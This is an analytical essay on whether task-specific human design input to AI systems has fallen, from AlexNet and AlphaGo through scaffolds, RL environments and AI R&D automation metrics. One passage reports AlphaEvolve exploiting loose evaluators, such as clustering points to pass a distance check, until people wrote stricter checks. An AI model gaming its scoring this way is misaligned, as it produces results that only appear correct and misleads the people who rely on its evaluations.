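The formula hardly changes small numbers but turns 10,000 into about 9.2. Earlier world models also needed different settings for detailed scenes and simple graphics, and Hafner and colleagues found a combination of techniques that handles both. They removed the techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that each was critical for some tasks but might make no difference to others. Finding the techniques took expert work, but the experts were designing for tasks in general.

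DreamerV3 used one set of hyperparameters to match or beat specialised methods in eight domains totalling more than 150 tasks, including Atari and simulated robots. A few choices still varied, including the replay ratio, which controls how much the system trains on each piece of experience. Hafner and colleagues set it separately for each benchmark to fit the amount of experience allowed.

They also applied the default settings to the video game Minecraft, where tuning would have taken too long. To obtain a diamond, a player has to find or make 12 items in sequence, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 found diamonds in all ten training runs without any human examples, using one GPU for nine days per run. An earlier system that first imitated human players had used 720 GPUs for nine days. But people had made the task easier by providing ready-made commands for crafting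 objects. They had also made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because a system that explores at random would almost never hold down a button for hundreds of steps in a row.

People may still tune a system when they apply it to a new domain. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) adapted DreamerV3 to drone navigation and tested different network sizes and training sequence lengths. The best configuration predicted clearly better than the alternatives, but it was the same one in all four environments, so the researchers only needed to find it once.

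### The seven systems compared

| System | Input | Rules and reward | Labels or human games | Search | Settings tuned per task | Result | Computation for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Pixels | None | 1.2 million labelled photographs | None | Built for one task | 17.0% error, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner | 2 GPUs for 5–6 days |
| DQN (2015) | Pixels | Game score | None | None | None across 49 games | Over 75% of a human tester's score on 29 games | Only partly reported |
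| AlphaGo (2016) | Board and hand-made features | Rules, symmetries, win or loss | Human games | Tree search with the rules | Built for one task | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Only partly reported for the version that beat Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Board | Rules, symmetries, win or loss | None | Tree search with the rules | Search tuned for Go | Beat earlier versions of AlphaGo | 3 days for a short run, far longer for the full one |
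| AlphaZero (2017) | Board, in a format for each game | Rules and result | None | Tree search with the rules | Exploration and maximum game length | Beat the champion programs in chess and shogi | 5,064 TPUs for 9–34 hours per game |
| MuZero (2019) | Board, in a format for each game, or pixels | Legal moves in the actual position, result or score | None | Tree search with a learned model | One group for board games, one for Atari | Matched AlphaZero; 2,041% median on Atari | 1,016 TPUs per board game, 40 per Atari game |
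| DreamerV3 (2025) | Pixels or sensor readings | Reward | None | None | Replay ratio for each benchmark | Matched or beat specialised methods in eight domains | 1 GPU per run |

TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. Both TPUs and GPUs became much faster over these years, so chip counts are only a rough measure of the computation used.

### Marcus's objection

The AlphaGo Zero paper's title refers to mastering Go "without human knowledge", and its abstract describes learning *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. Marcus called these claims overstated. Programmers had built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the layout of the board and the rules. They also knew the subject well, since ten of the paper's 17 authors had worked on AlphaGo and another, Fan Hui, had been European Go champion four times. People who understood both games also decided to use board symmetries for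 Go but not for chess.

Marcus also argued that DeepMind's earlier Atari player came closer to a blank slate than AlphaZero did. It had no built-in rules, no input format designed for a particular game, no extra training examples derived from symmetries and, most importantly in his view, no tree search. The systems of 2016 and 2017 therefore had more built-in machinery than the one of 2015, so the decline was not steady. Marcus suspected that the Atari player would have failed at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo owed part of its strength to the extra structure.

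However, he compares systems that did different tasks. For Go alone, each version from AlphaGo to MuZero had less task-specific design than the one before. Both observations can be true, because a harder task may require more built-in design at first, which people then gradually remove. The trend will look steady if one follows a single task, but uneven if one follows the newest system of each year.

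MuZero, which appeared about two years later, overcame part of Marcus's objection. He had written that the Alpha programs could not learn the rules of a new game and relied entirely on programmers to supply them. MuZero learned a substitute for the rules that was good enough for planning. Marcus had also expected that a system for both video games and board games would need a broader set of built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems. He was largely right, since MuZero brought tree search to Atari and added a learned model, although both additions were general-purpose.

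The evidence is mixed on whether tree search is essential. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with one like DQN's and removed the search. The system learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Yet DreamerV3 later beat MuZero on Atari without tree search and with much less computation. In Go, every system in the series depended on tree search.

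Marcus's complaint about flexibility still applied to MuZero. People can play Go on a board of a different size, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning the game. Marcus also warned against generalising from the series. DeepMind's strategy was to succeed at a task and then remove as much built-in machinery as possible. In his view, success with little machinery in Go, chess and shogi shows that little may be enough for similar games, in which two players take turns with no hidden information and no element of chance, but is much weaker evidence about other kinds of task.

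### Counting resources as well as scores

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues charted the Alpha programs by playing strength, computation and human input, which they measured by the rating of the players each system had learned from. They looked for the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on another. The front included AlphaGo Zero but not the first version of AlphaGo, which had played Fan Hui, because AlphaGo Zero was stronger, used less computation and learned from no human players.

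The version that beat Lee Sedol was also on the front. AlphaGo Zero was stronger and used no human games, so the older program must have been there because it needed less computation. AlphaGo Zero used more computation than that version in place of human examples, which fits Sutton's account, but it used less of both than the first version.

AlphaZero was not on the front, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues still considered it a breakthrough because it could learn several games, an advantage their chart did not measure. They also noted that hand-made Go features require nothing extra when the program plays another match but may matter a great deal when someone adapts it to another game.

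Their Atari chart compared 20 systems by score and computation. Developers of later systems generally paid more attention to efficiency, but one of the oldest and simplest methods was still on the Pareto front because it needed little computation. Mnih and colleagues grouped it with methods that relied on extra knowledge about Atari games. Task-specific design could still be a good choice for someone with little computing power.

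The Atari papers, like the Alpha papers, left much out. Only three of the 20 Atari entries had a full account of built-in knowledge, and only two had a full account of the software used. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had to estimate some of the computation from the methods involved or from later papers. Nobody could work out from these records how many hours people had spent on each game.

### Less design, but one network per game

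Go provides the best evidence that task-specific design fell, because the level of play did not fall with it. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, and MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero. Each system had fewer components made for Go than the one before. This comes close to the comparison that the definition of design input requires, because the task is fixed and the score is at least as high, but it counts components instead of hours. Removing some components probably saved more time than removing others, since designing Go features and preparing human games must have taken much longer than writing code to rotate a board.

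Computation rose steeply from AlexNet, which used two GPUs, to AlphaZero, whose chips were equivalent to about 62,000 GPUs by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' rough conversion. The trend then reversed. MuZero used about a fifth as many chips as AlphaZero for each board game, and DreamerV3 trained on a single, much more powerful GPU. More computation may have helped researchers discover that they could do without human games, but later systems did not need ever more of it to keep task-specific design low.

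None of these methods produced a general player. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well. The designers of DQN and MuZero could likewise reuse the learning method for a new game but had to train a new network each time. DreamerV3 extended this approach to far more tasks, but what it learned in Minecraft did not help it play Atari games. Hafner and colleagues left training a single world model across many domains to future research.

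## General models: did the human work fall or move elsewhere?

DreamerV3's designers trained a new network for each task, whereas developers train a foundation model once and other people then give it new tasks in words. The user has less to do, but the company that trained the model may have done the rest of the work in advance.

### Giving a task to a trained model

Before 2020, engineers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of that task, often thousands of them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many tasks without fine-tuning. For example, to sort a shop's customer messages into complaints, questions and praise, someone could write a one-line instruction, add a few messages each followed by the right category, and end with a new, unlabelled message. GPT-3 had learned to predict how text continues,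 and the most likely continuation here is the right category for the new message. The model's weights don't change, so whatever it picks up from the examples lasts only while they remain in its context, the text it can take into account at once.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot) and with as many examples as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 respectively, so a single example provided most of the benefit. Few-shot GPT-3 sometimes matched or beat the best fine-tuned systems, but it did poorly on some tasks however many examples it was given. Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did.

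For the shop, task-specific design fell from thousands of labels to a few minutes of writing. But GPT-3 often continued an instruction instead of following it, and fixing that took more human work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the system's outputs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They then used reinforcement learning to train the system to produce the kinds of output the contractors preferred. This supervision served many tasks at once, so it saved work for a very large number of users.

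### Programming contests with and without hand-made strategies

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It compares two successors to o1, a model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Engineers prepared o1-ioi specifically for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The later model, o3, had no strategy designed for programming contests.

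For o1-ioi, OpenAI first continued the reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. Its engineers then designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. Divide each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs per subtask, and group together programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
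3. Rank the groups using a learned quality score and penalties for failed tests, with the penalties tuned on earlier years' contests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the contest's limit, starting with the hardest subtasks.

With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the hand-made selection added 57 points. On the same six problems, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It received each problem whole and generated about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate.

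OpenAI also rated the models on CodeForces, a website that runs programming contests. The original o1 had a rating of 1673, and extra training on code raised it to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the rest of the hand-made strategy raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without any of this. It had learned to do some of the checking itself. For example, before submitting a fast program, it would write a slow but simple one and compare their answers.

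By the definition used here, task-specific hours fell, because people no longer had to design a selection procedure to reach o1-ioi's score. We can't tell why from this comparison. OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version it tested on the IOI problems also had newer training data. OpenAI also didn't report a run of o3 with the hand-made procedure, which might have scored higher still. o1-ioi could already produce very good programs, since it scored 362.14 with no selection strategy when OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem. This suggests that the engineers' procedure mostly helped it pick out its best programs.

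Someone also has to collect the problems and tests for reinforcement learning on programs. The paper credits six people with preparing data but does not give their hours. Specialised preparation also continued after o3. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline built for competitive programming, with selected problems, artificial reasoning examples, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of answers. Its developers then made another version for the 2026 IOI, using the 2025 contest to choose the adaptations. People may still do this work to get a higher score or a smaller model, even if a large general model can reach last year's score without it.

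### From formal language to English at the Mathematical Olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

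A year later, models solved five of the six problems (Fortune, 2026). *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports that one of them, a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini running in a mode called Deep Think, reached the gold-medal standard. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Nobody had to translate anything, and geometry no longer needed a separate system.

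People had to translate each problem, so translation counts as operation, and eliminating it does not by itself reduce design input. Replacing the geometry system and the formal prover with one general model does reduce it. But DeepMind also prepared its model specifically for the contest. According to its 2025 announcement, it used additional reinforcement learning, a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Some task-specific design remained, much of it now in the form of training data.

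Switching to English also added human work after the proof was finished. A compiler can check a Lean proof, but human experts have to check an argument in ordinary language, as Aarhus University notes in an account of AI for research mathematics. Olympiad judges marked the 2025 proofs as they would a student's.

### Research mathematics with and without a guide

Research problems have no official solutions to train on, and human involvement in solving them varies widely. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), some systems formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal help, while other results come from long conversations between a mathematician and a chatbot.

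Two results from late 2026 are near the two ends of that range. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition in a long list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Many computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) presented a faster method, and an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns the statistics of number-theoretic objects called class groups. Radar Digital reported that month that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

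Anthropic has described another case with little human input in more detail. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the zeta function. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. It found a new lower bound relating to the zeta function, but did not prove the hypothesis. Anthropic says that Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the result.

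These cases differ mostly in operation. Someone would have to repeat Pagano's guidance, like Sumner's encouragement, for the next proof. The contrast is therefore better evidence about acting autonomy than about how much design the models needed. Mathematicians also help to build such systems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which concerns moving from contest problems to professional research, has 28 authors, including Pagano and six other mathematicians. Any of their work that also helps with later proofs is design.

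### Teaching skills one at a time

Programming suits reinforcement learning because a program either passes its tests or fails. Most jobs have no ready-made test of success, so AI companies pay people to create one. Experts compare and correct a model's answers. They also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader, usually another model, can check one by one. Engineers build training environments, such as a copy of a shopping website with tasks for the model and a program that checks whether it completed them.

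Writing rubrics takes a lot of expert time. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical advice for which 262 doctors helped write 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, or almost ten per conversation. Writing rubrics for training involves the same kind of work. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, announced in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour, which works out to roughly 17,600 hours of work a day.

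Environments are expensive too. TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the field for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (January 2026) and heard that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained V3.2, released in December 2025, with more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, though AI agents generated many of them.

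A "task" in these figures is a single exercise, such as fixing one bug or booking one flight, and a model may practise thousands of exercises to learn one skill, so the figures do not translate directly into design input per task. Whether design work counts as task-specific also depends on how far the training carries over. An environment built around one accounting program is task-specific design if the model only gets better at using that program, but general design if the model gets better at office software as a whole.

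### Patel's argument that this shows weak general learning

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, thinks the money spent on environments is evidence about how well models learn. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), he observed that a supply chain of companies now teaches models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People do not need to practice every program they might use, because they can learn on the job. He argued that building in so many skills beforehand is a waste if models will soon learn that way too, and that human-level AI is not close if they will not.

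One of Patel's examples came from a conversation with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a standard problem and that training a model to do it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because human workers are valuable in that nobody has to set up a training process for each small part of their job, and those parts differ between laboratories and change over time.

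Companies might pay to teach models skills in advance even if the models could learn them during use, which weakens the inference from spending to poor learning. A company trains a model once and then runs millions of copies, so teaching a common skill in advance may be cheaper than having each copy learn it. Firms train new employees for similar reasons, although the employees could work much of it out alone. This argument is stronger for common skills, like using a browser, than for a procedure that only one laboratory follows.

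Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, had already offered another answer in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025). It compared reinforcement learning to language modelling before GPT-3, when engineers fine-tuned models separately for each task. Training on a much wider range of text then produced a model that could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Mechanize expected the same from training on thousands of varied environments, and estimated that the exercises needed might take a person about 10,000 years to complete. On this view, engineers need to build training for each skill only until they have a general learner. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the claim can be tested. If it is right, models should need fewer exercises to learn each new skill as the number of environments grows.

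Patel also considered the reply that companies need only teach models to do AI research, and the models will then work out how to learn on the job. He found it implausible that systems without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem human researchers have worked on for decades. Several 2026 results count against that doubt, since models have found proofs and algorithms that had long eluded experts. But they don't show whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job over months, which was the subject of his original complaint.

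Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. The microscope example has held up well, since GPT-6 Astra was still far worse than a dedicated network or people at identifying cells and tissue on slides in the tests by Rasheed and colleagues. But the same model learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 quickly. ARC Prize reports that, with a scaffold that let it keep its earlier reasoning, the model used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The games are small and closed-ended, so this is evidence of fast learning within one session, not of learning that accumulates over a career. The result also depends partly on the scaffold, so it can't all be credited to the model.

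### How much skill a scaffold supplies

ARC-AGI-3 offers an unusually direct view of the scaffold's contribution, because several groups have run the same model with different software around it. The scoring exaggerates the differences somewhat. If people typically need *h* moves to complete a level and the model takes *a*, the level's score is

(h / a)²

up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many moves as people do gets 25%, so a scaffold that halves the number of moves can quadruple the score.

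ARC Prize's Standard scaffold keeps the model's visible replies but discards the reasoning behind them after every move. The scaffold also drops the oldest part of the record once it exceeds 175,000 characters. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. ARC Prize's other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, uses features built by the model's provider to keep the reasoning and summarise old material. Neither scaffold contains any strategy for the games.

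Some teams did supply a strategy. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, a scaffold that makes models "play like physicists". The model writes the game's rules as a program, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. The table compares the same models' scores with the Standard scaffold and with another one. The scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

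| Model | Games | Standard scaffold | Other scaffold | Score with the other scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | 13.3% | Kept reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | 13.3% | Schema | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 public | 9.2% | Provider Adapter | 71.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | 62.7% | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Hidden | 49.8% | Provider Adapter | 97.5% |
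| GPT-6.2 Astra | Hidden | 70.3% | Provider Adapter | 100% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, better memory added 25 points, and a human-designed method of investigation took it most of the way to a perfect score. Schema's score is slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran the model at a higher reasoning setting on games where it had scored below 80 and kept the better result. Even so, people supplied a large part of the skill.

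GPT-6 Astra, released less than two months after Sol's memory experiment, needed much less of this help. ARC Prize found that it described unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. When it could also run code, it wrote tools for each game, including a maze solver to which it later added rules for combat and moving patrols. This resembles the method that Schema's designers prescribed, but nobody prescribed it to Astra. With the Adapter, Astra's score hardly depended on how much it reasoned, ranging from 96.7% to 99.9%, whereas with the Standard scaffold it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

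In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested which part of the Adapter matters by changing one component at a time for Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. Summarising old moves instead of dropping them raised the average score from 9.2 to 63.1. Removing a sentence that invites the model to keep notes lowered it to 36.3. The full Adapter, which lacks that sentence but gives the model its earlier reasoning back, reached 71.8. The exact size of each effect is unreliable because Lencevicius counted one run per game and setting, and two runs of one game with the same scaffold scored 58 and 18. He also chose games on which the Adapter was known to help. Still, the large gain from summarising suggests that much of the Standard scaffold's low score came from lost information.

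ARC Prize defends the Standard scaffold because it treats all companies' models alike, and believes that a future human-level system should succeed with it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with that scaffold, 81.2%, according to Faisal. The Adapter is the fairer test of how much task-specific design a model needs, because providers built its features for long conversations in general. By that test, models now need almost no task-specific design at the time of use to play these games.

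Weaker models still depend on people. In the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, entrants had to run freely available models on limited hardware without internet access. One entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), written by the entry's designer, attributes the result to many complementary choices. For example, the model tests guesses about the rules with short runs of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Some of the other work went into fitting a large model onto one graphics processor, which is a different problem from playing the games.

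In software repair, the gap narrowed over a longer period. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 real problems in software projects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% with a minimal scaffold and 63.7% with its developer's own scaffold. The later Gemini 3 Pro solved 74.2% and 76.2%, respectively. These comparisons are not perfectly controlled, and a higher-scoring model has less room to improve, but the later model did better with the minimal scaffold than the earlier one did with its developer's scaffold.

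### What outsiders can and cannot count

The work that fell is mostly what engineers and users did for a single task when they wanted it done, such as labelling thousands of examples, designing a selection procedure for contest programs, or telling a model how to investigate a game. In each of these cases, a later or more general model scored at least as well without that work. This supports premise 1, that design input per task has fallen, for anyone who uses a finished model.

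The evidence is weaker for the companies that train the models. They moved some of the work into supervision, rubrics and environments, which appear to take many hours. These hours count as task-specific design if they serve one skill, even if the work is done a year before a user asks for it. A task that seems to need only a sentence from the user may have required thousands of hours of work from the developer.

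Outsiders usually cannot tell whether the human work fell or moved elsewhere, because developers rarely publish a list of the skills they trained or the hours they spent on each. Even a new benchmark doesn't settle the question. The ARC-AGI-3 paper warns that a company could train a model on large numbers of artificial games resembling the benchmark's, and that a high score on hidden games would not reveal this. The published record therefore doesn't show whether a model learned to handle new games in general or its developers prepared it for games of this type. The score and the prompt would be the same in both cases, but the amount of human design would be very different.

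## When AI systems do the design work

Human design input can fall even if the amount of design work does not, because AI systems can do the work instead. Agents generated many of DeepSeek's training environments, and models wrote their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. Using AI to develop AI systems is called AI R&D automation. Its simplest form is an automated search, for which people must first decide which designs to include (the search space), how to score them, and how much computing power to use (the budget).

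### AutoML-Zero

Before 2020, automated design of neural networks mostly rearranged components that people had invented. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues at Google tried to do without those components. Each candidate design was a short program with one part that prepared the memory, one that turned an input into a prediction, and one that changed the memory after the program received the right answer. Each line applied one of 65 basic operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. None of them calculated derivatives, which training normally relies on.

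The search imitated evolution:

1. Start with a population of empty programs.
2. Pick a few at random and find the one that scores best on some small learning tasks.
3. Copy it and change the copy at random, for instance by adding a line, deleting one, or altering which values a line uses.
4. Score the copy, add it to the population, discard the oldest program and repeat from step 2.

Evolution produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error, all over again. It also produced known refinements, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. The test task was to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny images. The best evolved program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed neural network and 77.7% for a linear model.

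Real and colleagues still chose the operations, the three-part format, the size of the memory, the scoring tasks and the number of programs to try. They also had to work out afterwards what the winning programs did, which was possible because the programs were short. The search rediscovered decades-old ideas starting from very little, but the evolved programs were tiny by the standards of 2020 and did not replace the methods people were using.

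### DiscoRL

DeepMind applied the same idea to reinforcement learning and got a method better than the hand-designed ones. In DQN, people wrote the formula for the target that the network learned to match. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a discovered rule in which a second neural network produces the targets instead.

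Many copies of a learning system, called agents, play different games. Each agent's network outputs a probability for every action, along with two lists of numbers that have no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in a stretch of the agent's play, including its rewards, and outputs targets for the probabilities and both lists. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. After several such adjustments, the software calculates how small changes to the meta-network's weights would have affected the agent's later rewards, and shifts those weights in the direction that would have increased the rewards.

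The rule learned from 57 Atari games scored higher on those games than any earlier method, including MuZero. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to discover it, so its advantage was not limited to Atari. Discovering the rule took about as much gameplay as three ordinary training runs across the 57 games, but it used around 1,000 TPU cores for 64 hours.

People fixed more of the design here than in AutoML-Zero. Oh and colleagues designed both networks, decided that the agent should learn by matching targets, and kept one conventional quantity, an estimate of each action's value, among the agent's outputs. They also chose the games, whose own rewards served as the score. But the learned rule is harder to read than AutoML-Zero's programs because it is stored in the weights of a network. The researchers' analysis explained only part of how it works. They found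 that the unlabelled numbers often changed shortly before large rewards or changes in the agent's behaviour.

Training an agent on a new game takes about as much task-specific work with DiscoRL as with DQN. The search that produced DiscoRL replaced general design work that reinforcement learning experts had done for decades.

### AlphaEvolve

Random changes rarely improve a long program, so *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses language models to propose changes. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any version and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve puts some earlier versions and their scores in a prompt, and a Gemini model suggests edits. The evaluator scores the result, and AlphaEvolve saves promising versions for later prompts.

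AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. It also improved the systems used to build AI. A scheduling rule it wrote for Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to do this kind of optimisation, which might have taken engineers months. Because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, the model helped to speed up its own training, but a 1% saving is far too small to amount to a runaway process.

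Much of the human work went into the evaluator. When the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), they found that AlphaEvolve would exploit any looseness in the scoring. For example, if a check on the distances between points allowed for small numerical errors, a program could score well by placing points almost on top of one another. People had to notice this and write a stricter check.

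METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI discoveries in general. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observes that many came from generic prompts that seem to contain no expertise about the problem. But expertise may have gone into choosing the problem, training the model or verifying the solution. In AlphaEvolve's case, an evaluator used for only one problem is task-specific design, even if the user writes nothing else.

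### A scale for automation in AI companies

Frontier AI companies do many kinds of work that no automatic evaluator can score, such as deciding which of two unfinished projects deserves more computing power. Measuring how much of this work AI does requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, but its entry for computer research scientists lists tasks as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software.

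Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large computer clusters, and keeping the service to users stable. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever its parts might be automated at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that depend on taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, because experts disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

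Each task gets a rating for how far current AI automates it.

| Rating | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI helps occasionally, for instance with looking things up, but the work is done as before |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces |
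| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Between ratings 2 and 4, people move from designing to supervising, so human design input falls while their operation and review work remains and may grow.

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. The list also describes how people do research now. Human researchers write memos to share their findings, but AI systems may not need memos, so a task could disappear without anyone automating it. Future systems might also make progress in ways the list does not include.

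### Anthropic's figures

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI R&D the company's own models do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first measure, Anthropic adopted Epoch AI's scale. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the rating.

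By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

The rise is very steep, but the scale may account for part of that. A task counts toward the 26% only once it crosses the line between "collaborates" and "leads". If many tasks were just below that line in February, a moderate improvement in the models could have moved a quarter of the work above it in six months. The two August figures also imply that roughly two-thirds of the work was at "collaborates", where a person still makes the decisions.

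The method has other limits. Claude rated its own contribution, so any tendency to overrate it would raise the figure. Decisions people make in conversation may leave no document to sample. Any single percentage also depends on how much weight each category gets. Choosing the direction of the next model might be one category among hundreds, even though it affects most of the others.

Anthropic's earlier staff survey, which relied on people's own judgement, suggested much less autonomy. Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 how they used Claude. On average they used it in 59% of their daily work, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check, self-contained or boring, and kept high-level design for themselves. Some took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed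 no checking, which is a stricter standard than "leads", so the survey and the 26% figure do not form a trend.

Outside checks on such figures are still limited. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

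### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured success at particular tasks rather than the share of work. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that the 46% refers to tasks researchers delegated to agents, not to all of OpenAI's research. Researchers choose what to delegate, and that choice can move the figure in either direction. If they learned to delegate only the tasks that suit agents, the figure would rise without any improvement in the models. It would understate improvement if researchers responded to better models by delegating harder problems.

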